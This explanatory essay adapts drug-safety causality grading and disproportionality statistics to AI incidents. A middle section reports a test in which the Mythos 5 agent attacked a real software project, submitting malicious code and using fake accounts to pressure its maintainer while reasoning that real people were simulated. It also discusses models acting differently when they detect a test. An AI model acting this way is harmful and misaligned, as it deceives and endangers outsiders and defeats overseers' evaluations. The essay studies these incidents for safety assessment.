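The dose question is the most likely to mislead. A doctor usually sets the dose of a drug, but users decide how long they spend with a chatbot. Someone entering a manic episode sleeps less and may type all night, so long hours may be a result of the illness rather than a cause of it. An assessor would need to know whether the hours rose before the first symptoms.

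The placebo question should be dropped, as it was when Gallagher and colleagues revised the scale for drugs. Running a different model in the same situation can partly replace it. The scale's point values shouldn't be reused either, because there are no data on how much weight any of these answers deserves for AI.

### Replay

Replay means restoring the recorded conditions of an incident and running the system again. It resembles rechallenge, in which a doctor gives a patient the suspected drug again, but it is usually a better test. A doctor can usually repeat the drug only once, at some risk, and the first reaction may have changed the patient. An investigator can restart an AI system from the same point hundreds of times, changing one factor at a time and using simulated tools so that nobody gets hurt.

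In an invented example, an online shop's AI agent sends a customer a £4,000 refund that the shop doesn't owe. The shop's instructions included "settle every complaint without involving staff". Investigators restore the model version, the instructions and the customer's messages, and connect the agent to a fake payment system. In 50 unchanged runs, the agent pays the refund 18 times (36%). In 50 runs with only that instruction removed, it pays 3 times (6%). Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 such experiments.

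The formula that Lane and colleagues used for prior odds works here too:

(36% − 6%) ÷ 6% = 5.

The odds are 5 to 1, a probability of 83%, that the original refund would not have happened without the instruction. This assumes that the instruction never prevents a refund that the agent would otherwise have paid. The estimate is also imprecise, because three refunds in 50 runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 17%, and at 17% the odds would be barely better than even. More runs would narrow the range, and running the agent again is much easier than finding another patient.

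The instruction came from the shop, so it is part of the suspect, and the result supports the behaviour link. If the removed sentence had come from the customer, the same numbers would have shown that the customer's wording mattered. The 3 refunds made without the instruction show that it wasn't the only cause. A different model might have paid nothing even with the instruction, and the investigators could test that next.

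A single rerun would have been almost useless. The agent did not pay in 32 of the 50 unchanged runs, so one rerun would have had a 64% chance of appearing to clear it, and five reruns in a row would all have done so about 11% of the time. Rare failures are even harder to rule out. Fifty clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, and a product with millions of users can do a lot of damage at far lower rates.

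Replaying an incident can test whether the AI system produces the reported behaviour, but not whether that behaviour caused the harm, because nobody can rerun how a customer or a person in a mental health crisis responded. Replay also requires the developer to have kept the version involved, along with the logs and any stored memory. If the developer has retired the model without preserving it, replay is impossible, and testing the newest version would be testing a different system.

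Another limit is that a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Anthropic's audits of its Mythos 5.2 model found internal signs in 43% of transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company hardly estimates how much this changes behaviour, or in which direction. An assessor would want both estimates when interpreting a replay that doesn't reproduce the incident.

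### A test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing whether AI agents could hack into a simulated network. In the worst run, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 targeted a real software project unrelated to the test. The agent submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, a student in Texas recognised the code as malware and warned the maintainer, who didn't accept the code. AISI (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

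Even without replay, comparing models can give useful evidence about the behaviour link. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI reviewed 122 runs of the challenge by several models and found actions against real people or organisations in 10 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 9 of these to Mythos 5, out of its 43 runs (21%), which leaves one in the other models' 79 runs (about 1%). The comparison is rough because the runs may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that the choice of model mattered a great deal.

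AISI then replayed the incident. When an agent's record grows too long, software condenses it into a summary, and the agent continues from there. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took such a summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code. They edited it and let the agent continue with simulated tools and no internet access. For each model, they ran 25 trials at each of nine levels, which ranged from 0 to 16 added clarifications that the maintainer was a real person outside the test.

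Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs with 16 clarifications, just as it had with none, where "continuing" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. If a factual mistake had caused the attack, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. When asked directly, the same model needed only about four clarifications, on average, to answer more often than not that the attack was outside the test and would cause harm.

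An explicit order was far more effective. When the investigators added a section to the summary forbidding any attack, only 3 of 25 runs continued. Three is still worrying, but the drop from 25 shows that the lack of a clear prohibition contributed to what happened. The added section also repeated that the targets were real and told the agent to undo its earlier actions, so the replay can't isolate the effect of the prohibition.

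Järviniemi and colleagues also checked whether the simulated environment had misled the model. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. Another model, Opus 5, reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen in the 25 runs and judged that the evidence pointed against any link between the maintainer and the test in 18 runs, neither way in six, and towards a link in one. Many of Mythos 5's stated reasons were invalid. For example, it treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence of a simulated person, though many human programmers use them. The investigators call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they could not confirm this without access to the training process.

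The replay has two gaps that matter for grading. It started after the agent had already picked its target, so it tests only why the attack continued. The investigators also never reran the original record unchanged. Its summary misleadingly described real people as "personas", and they replaced that wording in every run. This correction should have made an attack less likely, so the high rate is still convincing, but nobody knows how much the original wording contributed.

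Comparisons with other models are harder to interpret. Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never continued the attack in 225 runs. In a separate set of 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, so two versions of a model can behave very differently. But a possible test of their conduct came up much more often in the newer models' reasoning than in Mythos 5's, where it appeared in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether better training or awareness of testing explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues don't think their data can settle the question.

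Suspicion can also bias a replay the other way, because a model whose reasoning treats the victims as fake may attack more readily than it would in real use. In 89% of the invented scenarios, the output of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra described its tool results as fabricated, and the investigators left the model out of their main analysis of the incident.

Anthropic's own assessment matters because the company knows the model best, but it also has the most to lose. In this case it called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" rather than playing it down. AISI had an interest too, since it had designed the test. The two organisations published separate analyses, and AISI is sharing the transcripts with a third group, METR, for an independent review, which is more scrutiny than most AI incidents will get.

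### When several causes combine

AISI accepts that its own choices helped make the incident possible. It had deliberately enabled internet access and disabled the usual cyber safeguards. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to avoid the internet. According to 新智元's *糟糕，ChatGPT和Claude“攻击”真人了* (2026), a Chinese press account of AISI's report, the test had also wrongly marked the normal way into the network as out of bounds, so the agent looked for another. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that the common failure in this and similar incidents was the lack of monitoring.

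Fault-tree analysis is a way to organise causes like these. Engineers developed it in the early 1960s to study how a missile might launch by accident. The analyst puts the unwanted event at the top and works down through the conditions that could produce it. An AND gate means that the event above it needs every condition below. An OR gate means that any one is enough. If the conditions are independent and have probabilities *p* and *q*,

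AND: *p* × *q*

OR: 1 − (1 − *p*) × (1 − *q*).

For the AISI incident, the top event would be malicious code reaching the project's users. That requires the agent to submit the code AND the maintainer to accept it. If the chances of those were 20% and 10% (invented figures), the chance of the top event would be 2%. The submission in turn required a model inclined to attack outsiders AND an open internet connection AND nobody watching closely enough to stop it.

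Removing any condition under an AND gate prevents the event, so each condition is a cause by Lane and colleagues' test, and asking whether the model or the internet connection "really" caused the incident makes little sense. The tree is more useful for showing where a change would have prevented the incident.

Fault trees suit chatbot cases less well. A user's mood affects what they type, which affects the replies, which affect the mood again. A fault tree can't represent this loop, and the conditions in such a conversation are far from independent.

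Misuse can also contribute to an incident alongside the system. If a fraudster gets a model to write a convincing scam, the scam depends on both the request and the model's compliance. The assessor should record the misuse as a contributing cause without automatically lowering the grade. Replaying the request on other models can help show whether this model's properties made a difference. They did if other models refuse the request, but probably didn't if it was an innocent-looking translation that any system would have done.

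A user's vulnerability is trickier because it can work in two ways. An earlier illness might explain the crisis without the chatbot, or it might make the person more susceptible to the chatbot. Take some invented rates for psychiatric crises over six months:

| | Crises per 1,000 without heavy chatbot use | Crises per 1,000 with it | Extra crises per 1,000 | Probability that the use caused a given user's crisis |
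|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with an earlier illness | 40 | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| People without one | 1 | 3 | 2 | 67% |

In this example, heavy use does five times as much harm among people with an earlier illness as among people without one, but any single crisis in the first group is less likely to be due to the chatbot. A developer that dismissed each of these cases as "probably the illness" would be right about most of them but would miss most of the harm. *Digital Adverse Events*, a preprint on chatbots and mental health, sensibly classifies user vulnerability and system features separately, without assuming that either caused the event.

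### A draft scale and two graded cases

The scale below is an illustration, modelled on the six WHO-UMC categories. Nobody has tested it. The assessor grades each link separately.

| Grade | Behaviour link | Harm link |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Logs show the behaviour, replay of the original conditions reproduces it, and changing the system largely removes it | Records show each step from the behaviour to the harm, and nothing else can explain the harm |
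| Probable | Logs show the behaviour, and requests, planted text or faulty tools are unlikely to explain it by themselves | The timing fits, and other causes are unlikely to explain the harm by themselves |
| Possible | Something outside the system could explain the behaviour equally well | The timing fits, but illness, events or other people could explain the harm equally well |
| Unlikely | The logs contradict the report, or an outside cause explains the behaviour much better | The harm began first, or another cause explains it much better |
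| Conditional | The assessor is waiting for logs that still exist | The assessor is waiting for medical, police or technical records |
| Unassessable | The logs are missing or contradictory, and nobody can recover them | The records are missing or contradictory, and nobody can recover them |

Assessors should publish the grades for both the behaviour link and the harm link. If a reader wants a single grade, it should be no higher than the lower of the two, because the system caused the harm only if both links hold. If the behaviour link has a 70% chance of holding, and the harm link has a 70% chance of holding when the behaviour link does, the chance that both hold is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, so a case with two "probable" grades may not be "probable" overall.

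The AISI incident is rated "probable" on the behaviour link, close to "certain". Full logs are available, other models rarely did anything similar in the same challenge, and the behaviour persisted through every factual correction. The test's design contributed, but it alone doesn't explain why one model acted this way so much more often than the rest. The case falls short of "certain" because nobody replayed the original conditions unchanged or from the beginning, and because the model that never attacked may have recognised that it was being tested. Another assessor might reasonably choose "certain", arguing that the edits only made the replay harder to fail.

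Malicious code never ran on anyone's computer, so if that is what harm means, the incident was a near miss and the harm link has no grade. But the agent deceived real people and took up their time. If an agency counts that as harm, the link is "certain", because the messages and fake accounts were themselves the harm.

The other case is invented. A 34-year-old man with bipolar disorder talks to a chatbot for several hours a night over six weeks, and a hospital then admits him with delusions. His sister tells a newspaper that the chatbot encouraged him to believe he had a special mission. He has deleted his account, the developer no longer has the conversations, and nobody knows which version he used.

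The behaviour link in his case is "unassessable" because nobody can check what the chatbot said or what he typed to prompt it, though his sister may well be right. The harm link is at most "possible", because bipolar disorder can produce the same delusions without a chatbot, and even that rating depends on her account being accurate. His long hours with the chatbot don't strengthen this link, since they may have been an early symptom.

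The original Naranjo points would make the assessment look more certain. The case would gain two points for timing and one because the hospital confirmed the delusions, and lose one because his illness could have caused them on its own. The total of 2 would rate as "possible", and the score would not show that the most important evidence was missing.

If the developer later found the conversations in a backup, the behaviour link would become "conditional" while the assessor waited for them. If they showed the chatbot agreeing, unprompted, that he had a mission, the behaviour link could rise to "probable". The harm link would probably stay at "possible" unless the messages also showed that he had been well when the agreement began.

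## Finding drug and reaction pairs that are reported unusually often

Grading deals with one case at a time. When ACE inhibitors such as lisinopril were new, a doctor who saw one patient with a dry cough had good reason to blame a cold, but an agency with 100,000 reports on file could check whether coughs made up an unusually large share of the reports about the patient's drug.

The agency's database lacks the exposure data needed to calculate the rate of cough among people taking the drug.

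*Disproportionality analysis* gets round the problem by comparing the reports on one drug with the reports on all other drugs. If 3% of the drug's reports mention a cough and only 1% of the others do, the drug and the cough appear together more often than expected from the rest of the database. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) explains the reasoning. The other reports cover a wide mix of medicines, most of which don't cause coughs, so their 1% roughly reflects how often patients on any medicine happen to cough. *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) traces the first published attempt to Bruno Stricker's 1992 study of the antibiotic cefaclor and an allergic reaction called serum sickness.

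### Four measures from one table

Suppose an agency's database holds 101,000 reports, of which 1,000 concern the new blood-pressure drug. The numbers are invented.

| | Cough | Other events | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 1,000 | d = 99,000 | 100,000 |
| Total | 1,030 | 99,970 | 101,000 |

The *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR) is the share of the drug's reports that mention the event, divided by the same share for all other drugs:

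PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 3% ÷ 1% = 3.0.

Thirty reports is a small number, so chance could have pushed the ratio up or down. To get a 95% interval, the analyst divides and multiplies the PRR by

exp(1.96 × √(1/a − 1/(a + b) + 1/c − 1/(c + d))) = 1.43,

which gives a range from 2.1 to 4.3. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 1/a term, the 30 reports of the drug with the cough.

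The *reporting odds ratio* (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

ROR = (a × d) ÷ (b × c) = (30 × 99,000) ÷ (970 × 1,000) = 3.06.

Its interval runs from 2.1 to 4.4. The two ratios stay close unless the event makes up a large share of the drug's reports. *Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* (Zyryanov, Terehina and colleagues, 2025) reports a PRR of 15.4 and an ROR of 17.2 for severe skin reactions with the diabetes drug linagliptin in Russia's national database.

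The *information component* (IC) compares the number of reports observed with the number expected if the drug and the event had nothing to do with each other. The drug accounts for 1,000 of the 101,000 reports, so it should have about the same fraction of the 1,030 coughs:

expected = 1,000 × 1,030 ÷ 101,000 = 10.2

IC = log₂(observed ÷ expected) = log₂(30 ÷ 10.2) = 1.56.

An IC of 0 means as many reports as expected, and each extra point means twice as many.

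The *empirical Bayes geometric mean* (EBGM) also starts from observed ÷ expected, which is 2.9 here. It then adjusts this ratio using all the other drug-event pairs in the database, so this table alone isn't enough to calculate the EBGM.

The thresholds below are the usual ones given in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024).

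| Measure | Value in the example | Usual threshold |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | 3.0 (2.1 to 4.3) | Lower end of the 95% interval above 1, and at least 3 reports (sometimes 5) |
| PRR, older rule | 3.0, chi-square 37 | PRR of at least 2, chi-square of at least 4, and at least 3 reports |
| ROR | 3.06 (2.1 to 4.4) | Lower end of the 95% interval above 1, and at least 3 reports (sometimes 5) |
| IC | 1.56 | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 |
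| EBGM | Depends on the whole database | Lower end of the 90% interval at least 2 |

Chi-square measures how far the counts differ from what chance alone would produce. The example passes every test we can apply using the table.

A pair that passes is called a *signal of disproportionate reporting*. It flags a group of reports that staff must read before deciding whether to take the matter further. Despite the name, it isn't yet a signal in the usual sense of information that deserves investigation.

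Each agency builds its own rule from these parts. *The Impact of Mandatory Reporting of Non-Serious Safety Reports to EudraVigilance* (Candore, Monzon and colleagues, 2021) describes EMA's rule. EMA's software calculates the ROR separately for five world regions. It flags a pair if, in at least one region, the lower end of the interval is above 1 and there are at least five reports, or three for drugs under extra monitoring. The event must also be on a list of medically important events, so a dry cough would probably never qualify.

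Some studies, such as *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists*, apply all four measures and accept only pairs that pass every one. But all four measures use the same reports, so if those reports are biased, the measures will all be wrong together. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between four separate studies would be.

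### Why small counts need shrinking

If another drug has only 10 reports and an event has 100, in a database of 100,000 reports, the expected number of reports of the two together is 10 × 100 ÷ 100,000 = 0.01. A single such report would be 100 times the expected number.

A pair like this has only about a 1% chance of producing a report by coincidence, but a large database has a vast number of possible pairs. Among 100,000 pairs this rare, about 1,000 would show a hundredfold excess by chance, and they would rank above the pair with 30 reports and a ratio of 3.

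The ordinary confidence interval does little to prevent false alarms. For the single report, the PRR's interval runs from about 16 to 650, far above 1, so only the requirement for three reports stops the pair from passing. *Post-marketing surveillance of upadacitinib*, an analysis of blood clots and an arthritis drug, uses the IC alongside the ROR because the ROR can raise false alarms when there are few reports.

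The usual version of the IC deals with this by adding a half to both numbers:

IC = log₂[(observed + ½) ÷ (expected + ½)].

For the single report, the IC is log₂(1.5 ÷ 0.51) = 1.56, so the hundredfold excess shrinks to about threefold. For the 30 coughs, it is log₂(30.5 ÷ 10.7) = 1.51, hardly different from before. The two pairs now have nearly the same IC, but the interval for the coughs is about 0.9 to 2.0, while the one for the single report is about −2.2 to 3.2 and fails the test. The rare pair would need three reports to pass, so shrinkage gives roughly the same result here as the rule of three reports.

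This is a Bayesian method, like Lane and colleagues' method for single cases. Adding the halves amounts to assuming, before looking at the data, that the true ratio is probably near 1. A single report can't move the estimate far from 1, but 30 reports can. The EBGM takes its starting assumption from the database instead. An algorithm called the Multi-item Gamma-Poisson Shrinker uses the ratios for all pairs to estimate how common large ones are. It then pulls each pair's ratio towards that overall pattern, most strongly where there are few reports. The EBGM is the average of the ratios that remain plausible for the pair, taken on a logarithmic scale.

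Shrinkage only corrects for chance. If a drug's 30 reports came from one law firm's clients, it would leave them almost untouched.

### What moves the ratio when the risk stays the same

Each row below changes one thing about the first example. The chance that the drug gives a patient a cough is the same throughout.

| What happens | Cough reports on the drug | Other reports on the drug | Coughs among comparison reports | PRR (95% interval) |
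|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 970 | 1.0% | 3.0 (2.1 to 4.3) |
| Publicity brings in 30 more cough reports | 60 | 970 | 1.0% | 5.8 (4.5 to 7.5) |
| The drug's other side effects halve | 30 | 485 | 1.0% | 5.8 (4.1 to 8.3) |
| Staff remove 10 duplicates | 20 | 970 | 1.0% | 2.0 (1.3 to 3.1) |
| Doctors report only half as many of the coughs | 15 | 970 | 1.0% | 1.5 (0.9 to 2.5) |
| Another drug adds 2,000 cough reports | 30 | 970 | 2.9% | 1.0 (0.7 to 1.5) |
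| Comparison with drugs for the same illness only | 30 | 970 | 3.0% | 1.0 (0.7 to 1.4) |

**Publicity.** Suppose a newspaper runs a story about the cough, and 30 patients who had been tolerating one send in reports. The PRR nearly doubles, and the new interval doesn't overlap the old one. The interval accounts only for chance, so it narrows as reports arrive, whether or not they are representative.

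This is stimulated reporting. In their review, Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of DPP-4 inhibitors, a group of diabetes drugs. Attention to a possible link with heart failure raised the number of reports before anyone had established the link. Publicity about one drug can also increase reports about similar drugs. After the cholesterol drug cerivastatin left the market, reports of severe muscle breakdown rose for other statins. But Cutroneo and colleagues also note that recent studies have found publicity less of a problem for signal detection than people used to think.

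Calculating the ratio at several dates is a sensible check. In the example it was already 3.0 before the newspaper story, so publicity can't explain the original flag. Publicity about the drug in general distorts the ratio less than publicity about the cough. If general publicity doubled the reports of every event for the drug, the PRR would still be 3.0.

If a new coating halved the drug's other side effects, the PRR for cough would also rise to 5.8, even though the drug had become safer. *Is it appropriate to conduct a disproportionality analysis* (Noguchi, Tachi and Yoshimura, 2025) explains that this happens because the comparison is with patients who had some other reaction. The database doesn't contain patients who had no reaction.

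For this reason, a PRR of 3 doesn't mean the drug triples the risk of a cough. These ratios are somewhat related to the risks measured in proper studies, and EMA cites this in its guideline as a reason not to set the threshold for the lower end of the interval above 1. Cutroneo and colleagues describe the relationship as moderate to weak and advise against using the ratios to compare the safety of two drugs. A ratio below 1 isn't evidence that a drug protects people either, since it may only mean fewer cases were reported.

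**Masking** happens when reports about one product hide a signal for another. Suppose a faulty inhaler makes many people cough, and 2,000 of them report it. Coughs now make up 2.9% of the reports on other drugs, so the new drug's 3% no longer stands out. The analyst can fix this by removing the inhaler's reports and recalculating the ratio, but has to suspect the problem first. Masking is most likely where one product dominates a database, as COVID-19 vaccines do in the American vaccine database.

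**The illness being treated may cause the reaction.** Doctors also prescribe drugs like lisinopril for heart failure, which can cause a cough. If most reports came from such patients, the drug might appear to cause the cough only because of who takes it. Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication. An analyst can test for it by comparing the drug only with other heart-failure medicines. If 300 of 10,000 reports on those medicines also mention a cough, the ratio falls to 1.0.

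*Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (Hammad, Naylor and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening with SGLT2 inhibitors, another group of diabetes drugs. An early analysis linked them to sudden kidney injury. The link disappeared when researchers compared them with other diabetes drugs, and later studies suggested that they may protect the kidneys.

The narrower comparison can also hide a real reaction. Some of the heart-failure medicines in the comparison might be closely related to the new drug and cause the same cough. Cutroneo and colleagues give the example of a cancer drug that damages the heart but may look normal beside other cancer drugs, because many of them damage the heart too. They recommend starting with the whole database and using narrower comparisons as a check.

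Other medicines a patient takes can mislead in a similar way. People with diabetes often take an ACE inhibitor such as lisinopril alongside a drug that lowers blood sugar, so reports of dangerously low blood sugar may list both as suspected causes.

**Duplicates.** If ten of the 30 cough reports repeated cases already on file, the true PRR would be 2.0, not 3.0. Real databases need a lot of cleaning. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide* started with 21.6 million records from the American database and removed 3.4 million (16%) as duplicates by keeping only one record for each case number. This method can't catch a case that two people reported separately. Zyryanov and colleagues started with 12,475 reports of severe skin reactions and had 7,011 left after removing duplicates and invalid reports.

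**Under-reporting** changes the ratio when doctors and patients are less likely to report one event than another. If they left out half of every kind of event in people on the drug, the ratio would stay the same. But if doctors blamed most coughs on winter colds, they might send in 15 cough reports instead of 30, and the drug would no longer pass the test.

Candore and colleagues took 37,154 reactions listed in the official information on medicines approved through EMA and found that 81% had never appeared in a spontaneous report in EudraVigilance. Some may have been reported but coded under a neighbouring term, and doctors have little reason to report a side effect that is already printed in the leaflet. Even so, a lack of reports is poor evidence that a drug doesn't cause a reaction.

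### Tests against known reactions

To test these methods, researchers need a list of reactions they already believe are real. They measure each method's sensitivity (here, the share of listed reactions it flags) and precision (the share of its flags that match a reaction on the list).

The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) describes a test of whether statistics could have given earlier warnings. Between September 2003 and March 2007, 532 reactions were added to the official information for 191 products, and 405 of them were medically important. EMA's researchers later applied a simple rule to the reports from those years, which required at least three reports and a PRR interval whose lower end was above 1.

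The rule flagged 217 of the 405 reactions (54%) before the usual methods had raised them, by an average of 2.45 years. That average excludes the 79 reactions it flagged later than the usual methods and the 109 (27%) it missed. The rule also produced 1,561 flags that needed evaluation, about seven for every reaction it caught early. Someone would have had to pick out the right ones without knowing which reactions would later prove real. The researchers concluded that agencies should use the method in addition to their established ones.

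Candore and colleagues' test was harder because it used the full list of 37,154 reactions, including many already found in trials. The table combines their main results with their supplementary figures.

| Reactions on the list | Minimum reports | Pairs flagged | Flags matching the list | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 46,309 | 4,577 | 12.3% | 9.9% |
| All | 5 | 30,483 | 4,143 | 11.2% | 13.6% |
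| Found after approval | 3 | 25,012 | 757 | 28.0% | 3.0% |
| Found after approval | 5 | 16,523 | 693 | 25.7% | 4.2% |

The sensitivity of 11% is low partly because no statistical method can flag a pair that nobody has reported. Of the 7,256 reactions with at least one report, the five-report rule flagged 57%. Reactions found after approval are a fairer test because the system exists to find them, and the rule flagged about a quarter of those.

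Precision is low in every row, though probably a little higher than measured, because the researchers counted a flag as false whenever the reaction wasn't on the list, even if the drug causes it. Still, most flags are false alarms. Lowering the minimum from five reports to three would find 434 more known reactions but add 15,826 flags, or about 36 for each extra reaction.

The study's original purpose was to see what happened when EMA began to require reports of non-serious reactions as well as serious ones. Adding the non-serious reports raised the number of flags by 5.5%. The researchers then shuffled these reports so that each drug and each event appeared as often as before but in random combinations, and the number of flags still rose by 4.4%. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from having more reports, regardless of their content, so a rise in flags should not be taken as a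 rise in discoveries.

EMA's guideline draws some practical lessons from this kind of research. The choice between the PRR, the ROR and the Bayesian measures matters much less than the thresholds the agency sets. Raising the minimum number of reports reduces false alarms better than requiring a higher ratio. Precision tends to fall as a drug gets older, so an agency might use stricter rules for old drugs than for new ones. In large international databases, analysing regions or age groups separately finds more real reactions with fewer false alarms, though small databases may not benefit. Hammad and colleagues are warier of subgroups because splitting the data leaves fewer reports in each group, so chance has a larger effect on the results. Results also differ between databases, so EMA advises each organisation to test its method on its own database.

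### The flood of papers and the READUS-PV guideline

Anyone with a computer can now do these calculations. The American database is free to download, and online tools produce the ratios in minutes. Because the reports are anonymous, researchers don't need formal ethics approval. The number of disproportionality papers in PubMed, the main index of medical research, rose from 40 in 2017 to 180 in 2021, according to a count that Noguchi and colleagues cite.

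Growth has been even faster since then. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* that the number of papers using the American database rose 5.6-fold between 2022 and 2025. The titles also became more alike, with the database's acronym, FAERS, appearing in 26% of them in 2022 and 55% in 2025. Spick and colleagues suspect paper mills, businesses that mass-produce manuscripts for sale, probably with help from generative AI, but acknowledge that they can't distinguish these from individual researchers using the same AI tools.

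Many of the papers are poor. Earlier reviews had found that over 75% of published analyses left out details needed to understand or repeat them, such as the threshold or the comparison group. More than two thirds overstated their findings, for example by claiming that the drug caused the event or calculating how often it occurs.

False alarms of this kind can do harm, because patients may stop taking a useful drug. Hammad and colleagues give the example of statins and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease. Early analyses found more ALS reports than expected among people on statins, but an FDA investigation and later studies found no increase in risk.

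READUS-PV is a guideline for reporting disproportionality analyses. *The Reporting of a Disproportionality Analysis for Drug Safety Signal Detection* (Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was developed. Thirty-four experts from universities, drug companies and regulators voted on 97 suggestions in two rounds, then settled the wording at a meeting where each item needed 80% support. The resulting checklist has 32 recommendations, grouped into 14 items, with another 12 recommendations for abstracts.

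Under the checklist, authors should explain why this kind of data suits their question, how they cleaned the data, and which reports they compared. They should give their thresholds, all results with confidence intervals, and any assessment of the individual cases. They should also declare any financial or legal interest in the drug and state that the analysis can't prove causation or measure how often a reaction occurs.

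Some papers now follow it. *Infectious Complications and Toxicities of the Teclistamab Plus Daratumumab Combination*, on two cancer drugs given together, reports testing 79 kinds of event without correcting for the number of tests, and states that about four positive results would be expected by chance alone. Readers can judge the findings much better with that information, although any false positives are still among the results.

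Hammad and colleagues, who work for the drug company Takeda, welcome the guideline but write that its practical value in reducing false positives "remains speculative". They wish its developers had tested it on existing papers to see whether it would have prevented misleading claims, though they concede that developers normally test reporting guidelines in use, after publishing them. They also want regulators, companies and academics to agree on which findings researchers should make public, and suggest that journals might reject papers that rely on disproportionality alone. Drug companies have an interest in fewer public alarms about their products, so these proposals to limit publication deserve more suspicion than the request for evidence.

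The request for evidence is reasonable. Fusaroli and colleagues claimed only that the checklist helps readers see what the researchers did, not that it measures whether a study is sound or a flag is real. In November 2024 they called the next three years crucial and promised to study whether authors follow the guideline and whether reporting improves. The number of papers based on the American database first rose above its earlier trend in 2024, the year the guideline came out. A checklist can get researchers to disclose more of a weak study's limits, but it doesn't give them a reason to publish fewer weak studies.

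## Counting and comparing AI incidents

Disproportionality analysis works for drugs because the databases are huge and reports about other drugs supply a background rate. AI incident data lack most of what the method relies on, so a ratio calculated the same way would be much weaker evidence that a chatbot has unusually many reports of self-harm.

### What disproportionality would need

The method needs several reports that pair the same product with the same event. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has about 1,600 incidents, while the large drug databases have tens of millions of reports. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted AIID incidents by the company that deployed the system and found 20 for OpenAI. If a type of harm makes up 2% of a database, a company with 20 incidents would be expected to have 0.4 of that type. It would need more than seven times that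 number to reach the usual minimum of three, so the method would miss any smaller excess.

The OECD's monitor has over ten times as many entries, but many cover events that already have an entry. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the monitor's software processes articles in a rolling four-day window, so a death and the lawsuit that follows months later may become two entries. Researchers can download only 100 results at a time.

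Product names can also be ambiguous or missing. The 2025 tally lists Tesla (39 incidents), Facebook (36), Google (28) and "unknown" (23). "Google", for example, could mean a search engine, a chatbot or a photo app.

Drug agencies code events in a single vocabulary, MedDRA, while AI incident databases use several competing classifications. People also disagree about which incidents belong in a category. When Mengesha and colleagues asked raters whether incidents matched a precisely worded question, the average kappa between raters was 0.56 for a question about injuries involving self-driving cars and 0.68 for one about chatbots. A language model agreed with the raters at least as well as they agreed with each other (0.69 and 0.81), so software might do this coding. But the test used only three or four raters per question and ran the model once.

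The lack of a suitable comparison group is probably the hardest problem to fix. Patients on almost any medicine can cough, but some AI systems can't cause certain harms. A chatbot, for example, can't run over a pedestrian. Comparing Tesla with the rest of the AIID would produce a huge ratio for collisions, mainly because Tesla makes cars. Chatbots need to be compared with other chatbots, which leaves even fewer incidents to analyze. One type of incident can also mask others. Abraham and colleagues counted 296 deepfake incidents when the AIID held 1,200, so an analyst looking for unusual levels of fraud would have to decide how to handle deepfakes, which made up about a quarter of the database.

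### The closest published work

Nobody seems to have published a disproportionality analysis of AI incidents. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest method, which tests whether a system harms some groups of users more than others. It compares a group's share of the reports with its share of the users. If young men are 10% of users but file 20% of reports, they are overrepresented by a factor of 2.

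Young men might simply be readier to report, so the method needs an assumption about that. If a group is overrepresented by at least a factor β, and it files at most *b* times as many reports per actual harm as the average user, then

risk in the group ÷ average risk ≥ β ÷ *b*.

With β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. The data don't determine *b*, so someone has to estimate it or choose a cautious value.

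Dai and colleagues tried this on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. They fed in the reports in the order they had arrived and tested 29 groups defined by age and sex. When set to detect overrepresentation by a factor of 2, the three versions of their test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 34, 61 and 69 reports, which would have been between late February and late March 2021. That is fast, but they already knew which reaction to look for and had government figures on who had been vaccinated. Their method is meant for reports by individuals about one system, so they exclude collections of news about AI accidents.

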